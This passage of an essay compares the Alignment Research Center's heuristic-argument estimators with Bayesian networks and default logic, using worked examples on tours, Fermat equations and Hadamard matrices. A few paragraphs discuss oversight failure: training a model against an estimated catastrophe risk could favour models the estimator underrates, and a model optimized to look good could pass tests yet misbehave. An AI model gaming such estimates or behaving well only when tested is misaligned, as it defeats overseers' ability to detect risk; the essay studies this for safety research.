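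This changes what an independence assumption means. A missing arrow in Henrion's apple network was a claim about orchards, and the pathologist could find that it was false. A circuit's definition specifies all the arrows, including those that show two gates share an input, so an estimator that treats those gates as independent does so to save computation. This presumption of independence is therefore closer to running Pearl's message passing on a graph with loops than to leaving out an arrow.

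McCarthy and Hayes asked where the numbers come from. For a heuristic argument about a circuit, they all come from the circuit's definition, an advantage neither predecessor had.

### Merging arguments that disagree

Christiano and colleagues work through an example in which two arguments can point in opposite directions. There are n towns, with a weighted arrow from each town to every other. A tour visits every town once and returns to the start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its arrows. The problem is to estimate the total weight of all (n − 1)! tours, which is very hard to compute exactly.

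The default estimate raises the average arrow weight to the power n and multiplies by the number of tours. A tour leaves each town exactly once, so one argument improves on this estimate by using the average weight of the arrows leaving each town. Another uses the average weight of the arrows entering each town. Suppose the first argument doubles the default estimate and the second divides it by four. If we presume that the two considerations are independent, we apply both corrections and get half the default estimate.

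Default logic produces two extensions for a conflict like Nixon's, whereas this method produces one number. Multiplying the corrections is much like multiplying likelihood ratios, as MYCIN's formula did in Heckerman's analysis, and it can go wrong for the same reason. When a few arrows have most of the weight, the merged estimate can be worse than the default.

To see why, imagine picking n arrows at random, with heavier arrows more likely. For these to form a tour, exactly one must leave each town and exactly one must enter each town. Both conditions fail if the same arrow comes up twice, so they are not independent. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat them as independent given that no arrow repeats:

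P(both conditions) ≈ P(one out of each) × P(one into each) / P(no repeats)

If each condition has probability 0.1 and the probability of no repeats is 0.5, this gives 0.02 instead of 0.01. In a Bayesian network, the fix would be to add a variable, "an arrow repeats", with edges to both conditions. Henrion recommended the same fix for cases where an independence assumption fails.

So merging resembles the networks, though a person had to notice the repeats. If some weights are negative, the two arguments can even give estimates of the total with different signs. To handle this, the paper estimates the positive and negative tours separately, which can produce large errors when the two totals nearly cancel. It has no general procedure for merging two arguments.

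### Withdrawing an estimate

A Bayesian network revises its probabilities by conditioning on observations, which can never lower a probability of 1, whereas a heuristic estimate can fall from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues give the example of whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers, the subject of Fermat's last theorem.

If we treat "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as unrelated, the expected number of solutions is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/a^(n−2) over all a. For n = 3 this sum grows without limit, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. But it grows so slowly that we expect only about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Then someone notices a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, so the solutions are not independent. Further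 work shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls to 0.

This is the Tweety pattern, in which an addition removes a conclusion that seemed certain. In network terms, the new argument adds arrows to the graph rather than giving the observed value of a variable. Conditioning covers this kind of revision only if each possible graph already has a probability, as in programs that learn networks from data.

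Most revisions are less dramatic. For n = 4, the estimated probability of a solution changes as follows:

| Argument added | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| A fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

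There is no solution, so the last two arguments, though valid, moved the estimate away from the truth. Default logic cannot express such small changes. Withdrawal can therefore be a complete reversal, as in default logic, or a gradual adjustment, as in a Bayesian network.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse, especially if someone selects which ones to present. Suppose we want the sum of 1,000 numbers, each 1 or −1. The default estimate is 0, which happens to be right because half of the numbers are 1. If someone computes 100 of the positive numbers and presents only those, the estimate rises to 100. If an opponent then presents 200 negative ones, it falls to −100. The estimate is certain to settle only when every number is known, which will never happen if there are 2^256 of them.

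A person who suspected that the evidence had been selected would discount it. A Bayesian network can also do this if it has a variable for how the evidence was chosen, much as the correct graph for the ten laboratory reports showed that nine were copies. The estimators that Christiano and colleagues prefer cannot, because a computed term affects the estimate only through its value, regardless of who chose the term. They concede that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them, and that in some cases the estimate never becomes reasonable in finite time.

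They do want each well-supported estimate, such as the density of twin primes, to have an argument that keeps it about where it is, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. They also propose a weaker condition called soundness, which requires that whenever arguments bring the probability of a true statement close to 0, there are further arguments that bring it back up. An estimator that always followed the longest argument could meet this condition, so soundness is only interesting alongside the other properties.

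The estimate could swing forever for some statements. One example is the statement G that, whatever arguments anyone gives, further arguments can bring the estimated probability of G down towards 0. An argument for G raises its probability, but a high probability is a reason to doubt G, so the estimate falls again. The default rule : ¬a / a has a similar problem, since each guess about its extension undermines itself. The estimator at least returns a number at every stage, and Christiano and colleagues consider the swinging acceptable for statements like G.

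The sum of 1,000 numbers is more worrying because it involves no self-reference. ARC also plans to train models to reduce the estimated frequency of catastrophe. This would favor any model for which the estimate is too low, so an estimator that is accurate on ordinary networks might fail on the networks this training produces.

### Ignoring what nobody has mentioned

A mechanistic estimator does not assume that the outputs it has yet to compute resemble those it has computed, so by default it infers nothing about the rest from them. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, it reasons only forwards, whereas sampling also reasons backwards. A Bayesian network does both. MYCIN had only rules from evidence to hypotheses, and ARC's estimator reasons only in the opposite direction. ARC's estimator therefore cannot treat a predicted effect as if it were evidence, as the default rules about the sprinkler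 did, but explaining away also has no role in its reasoning.

At this step, heuristic arguments are most like default logic, because "irrelevant" still has no definition for them. In a Bayesian network, d-separation determines exactly which facts the graph makes irrelevant. Loose definitions cause problems. For example, one model treats the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. Christiano and colleagues point out that we would allow arbitrary conclusions if we tried to improve this model by letting people prove facts about the primes and then considering only random sets for which those facts hold.

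For example, suppose we want to "show" that the primes have some property Q, which a random set has with probability one in a million. We can prove that the primes either have Q or begin with the first 10,000 primes, because the second part is true. But a random set is far less likely to begin with those primes than to have Q, so nearly all the sets that satisfy the combined statement have Q. The model now gives Q a probability close to 1. Maximum entropy had a milder version of this problem, since its conclusion about a short Swede depended on the wording of the rules.

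### Computing, and the search for structure

The simplest estimator works gate by gate, so it is local in the same way as Pearl's message passing. It also faces the same worst case. To get around this, ARC gives the estimator an explanation of the circuit's structure, so that the estimator does not have to find the structure.

That only helps if there is an explanation to give. ARC relies on the idea that if a computation behaves in a way that a simple heuristic argument makes very unlikely, there is a reason. According to *Returning to ARC*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". The explanation also has to be fairly short, because one can always "explain" why a circuit outputs 1 on every input by checking all the inputs, but that leaves each result as mysterious as the original fact.

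The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation. The square of any odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together are evenly divided between the two remainders, the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities now have such explanations, and that a thorough investigation of a new one would usually succeed within months or years, though explaining Chebyshev's observation took decades.

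Hadamard matrices are a harder case. These are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2^10,000 ways to fill in a table with 100 rows and columns. It has 4,950 pairs of rows, and each pair agrees in exactly half its places with probability 0.08. If we presume the pairs are independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is about 2^−8,000. Accounting for whether each row has an odd or even number of −1s raises it to about 2^−3,200. Yet mathematicians know how to construct one. The construction is a good reason for that size, but the Hadamard conjecture is that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4, and the familiar constructions cover only certain families of sizes. If the conjecture is true, the principle implies that a single reason covers them all.

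The principle is hard to refute because someone can always find an explanation later. The Alignment Research Center claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a better one would account for the failure. This is a little like defending a default rule by promising to list its exceptions as they come up.

A reason may also exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method could extract anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. Sampling works just as well on a scrambled program because it only requires running the program, but analyzing the code would not help an estimator. ARC's response is to monitor a network's training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. The builder of a Bayesian network writes down its structure, but nobody does this for a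 trained neural network, and monitoring its training is perhaps the nearest substitute.

ARC does not yet know what form the record should take. One suggestion is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so they are a very short description of the network. But recovering the weights from this description means repeating the training. ARC guesses that the estimator would need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. In 2026 ARC said that it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

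### Checking the answers

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed testing estimators on a collection of examples. Each would consist of a quantity, an informal argument about it and the estimate that the argument supports. Given the argument, a good estimator should produce that estimate and keep producing it despite attempts to change its answer. They planned to keep some examples private, so that nobody could build the expected answers into an estimator. Researchers had judged nonmonotonic logics in the same way, though without this precaution, using Tweety and the Yale shooting problem as the agreed cases.

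They also sampled from a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. For more than 75 per cent of them, they thought they could find a heuristic argument that would convince them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not measure their own bias or how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

ARC's later tests measure error against random sampling, which is more like the way researchers tested Bayesian networks. They are better in one respect, because anyone can find a small neural network's true average output to high accuracy by running it billions of times, whereas the scores for Pathfinder's answers depended on the opinion of the expert who had supplied its knowledge. But no such check is possible for a catastrophe with a probability of 10^−18, so people would have to trust the estimator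 because it had worked on events common enough to count.

They also could not judge the explanation by reading it. An expert can look at a default rule or a graph and object to it, as Henrion's pathologist did. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says that an explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program beats a given opponent, using less computation than playing the games. Such an explanation would not teach a person the rules of chess.

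### Two objections to the program

Logic and statistics may have less in common than the idea of a heuristic argument implies. Number theorists and statisticians both find that things often behave as if they were independent, but one theory need not cover both subjects, because simple patterns turn up in many unrelated subjects.

Circuits provide the best reply, because a single estimate can need both proofs and the presumption of independence. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, one argument proves that a circuit outputs 1 only when several apparently unrelated bits are all 1. If there are ten such bits and each is 1 half the time, presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/1,024. Another argument proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, which raises the estimate to about 1/512. The presumption of independence covers whatever the proofs leave open. The example shows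 that the combination is useful for some questions about circuits, but not that one formal language could cover all of mathematics. The proofs would also still be subject to the usual limits on what anyone can prove or compute.

The other objection concerns networks trained on real data. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but nothing in its weights could explain why Paris is the capital, so the estimator has to accept some facts about the world without explanation. If it can accept any regularity this way, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and would then be no better than sampling.

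The Alignment Research Center proposes to treat the data and the model differently. One can only measure how often people ask for help with homework, and measuring it is safe because nothing has optimized that frequency to deceive anyone. But training has optimized the model's weights to produce results that look good, so the analysis of the model still has to be mechanistic.

Suppose the inputs have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and the network outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. If we estimate the network's expected output by averaging its outputs on T sampled inputs, the expected squared error is about 0.00135/T. If we use the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs, and then calculate the probability of an input above 3 from the Gaussian formula, the error for large T is about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times lower.

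The gain depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If extreme inputs are more common than the formula implies, the calculated probability could be far too low, and a modest sample might not reveal the error. So the old question of where the numbers come from applies again when the inputs come from the world. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

### How much one precedent can show

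The success of Bayesian networks is only weak evidence that heuristic arguments will succeed to the extent that they resemble these networks. It is a single case with several possible explanations, and anyone who uses it as a precedent already knows the outcome.

Suppose we are undecided between two explanations of the rise of Bayesian networks. The first is that explicit independence and local algorithms were decisive, in which case networks had a 90 per cent chance of winning. The second is that data, applications and allies outside AI would probably have been enough, in which case the chance was 70 per cent. Learning that networks won raises our confidence in the first explanation from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. The dates favor the first explanation somewhat more than this, at least for the specialists, but they are still evidence from a single case.

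Even if the first explanation is right, its implication for ARC is unclear. Heuristic estimators have local algorithms, as Bayesian networks did. But a network's independence assumptions were explicit claims that people could dispute one at a time, whereas those in a heuristic estimate are mostly defaults that nobody has examined.

Other precedents suggest different prospects for heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues prefer to compare their aim with the formalization of proof, which transformed mathematics. One could also compare it with the other formalisms for uncertainty proposed in the 1970s and 1980s, few of which became standard. Default logic was disappointing as a general theory, but closely related ideas led to answer set programming, a useful tool. A method that explained only certain kinds of neural network might be similarly valuable.

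### What would change the comparison

Results on trained networks would be the most informative. ARC's executive director says in comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest ones, and that explaining a set of small networks called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. Heuristic arguments would look much more like Bayesian networks in the late 1980s if a modest list of relations were enough to beat sampling on AlgZoo and the same procedure then worked on larger networks. A fast way to fill in missing covariances for any list of pairs, without ever giving a square a negative average, would also make the two look much more alike.

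Heuristic arguments would look more like default logic if each new type of network needed its own exceptions, or if adding a correct argument for one quantity kept making the estimates of other quantities worse. The same would be true if estimates looked good on examples that researchers had selected but depended heavily on which arguments someone chose to present. It would be an especially bad sign if training pushed a model towards a low estimated risk and the model then misbehaved often enough for ordinary sampling to detect.

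Some of this evidence may come soon. In August 2026 ARC's executive director thought that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months. He also gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
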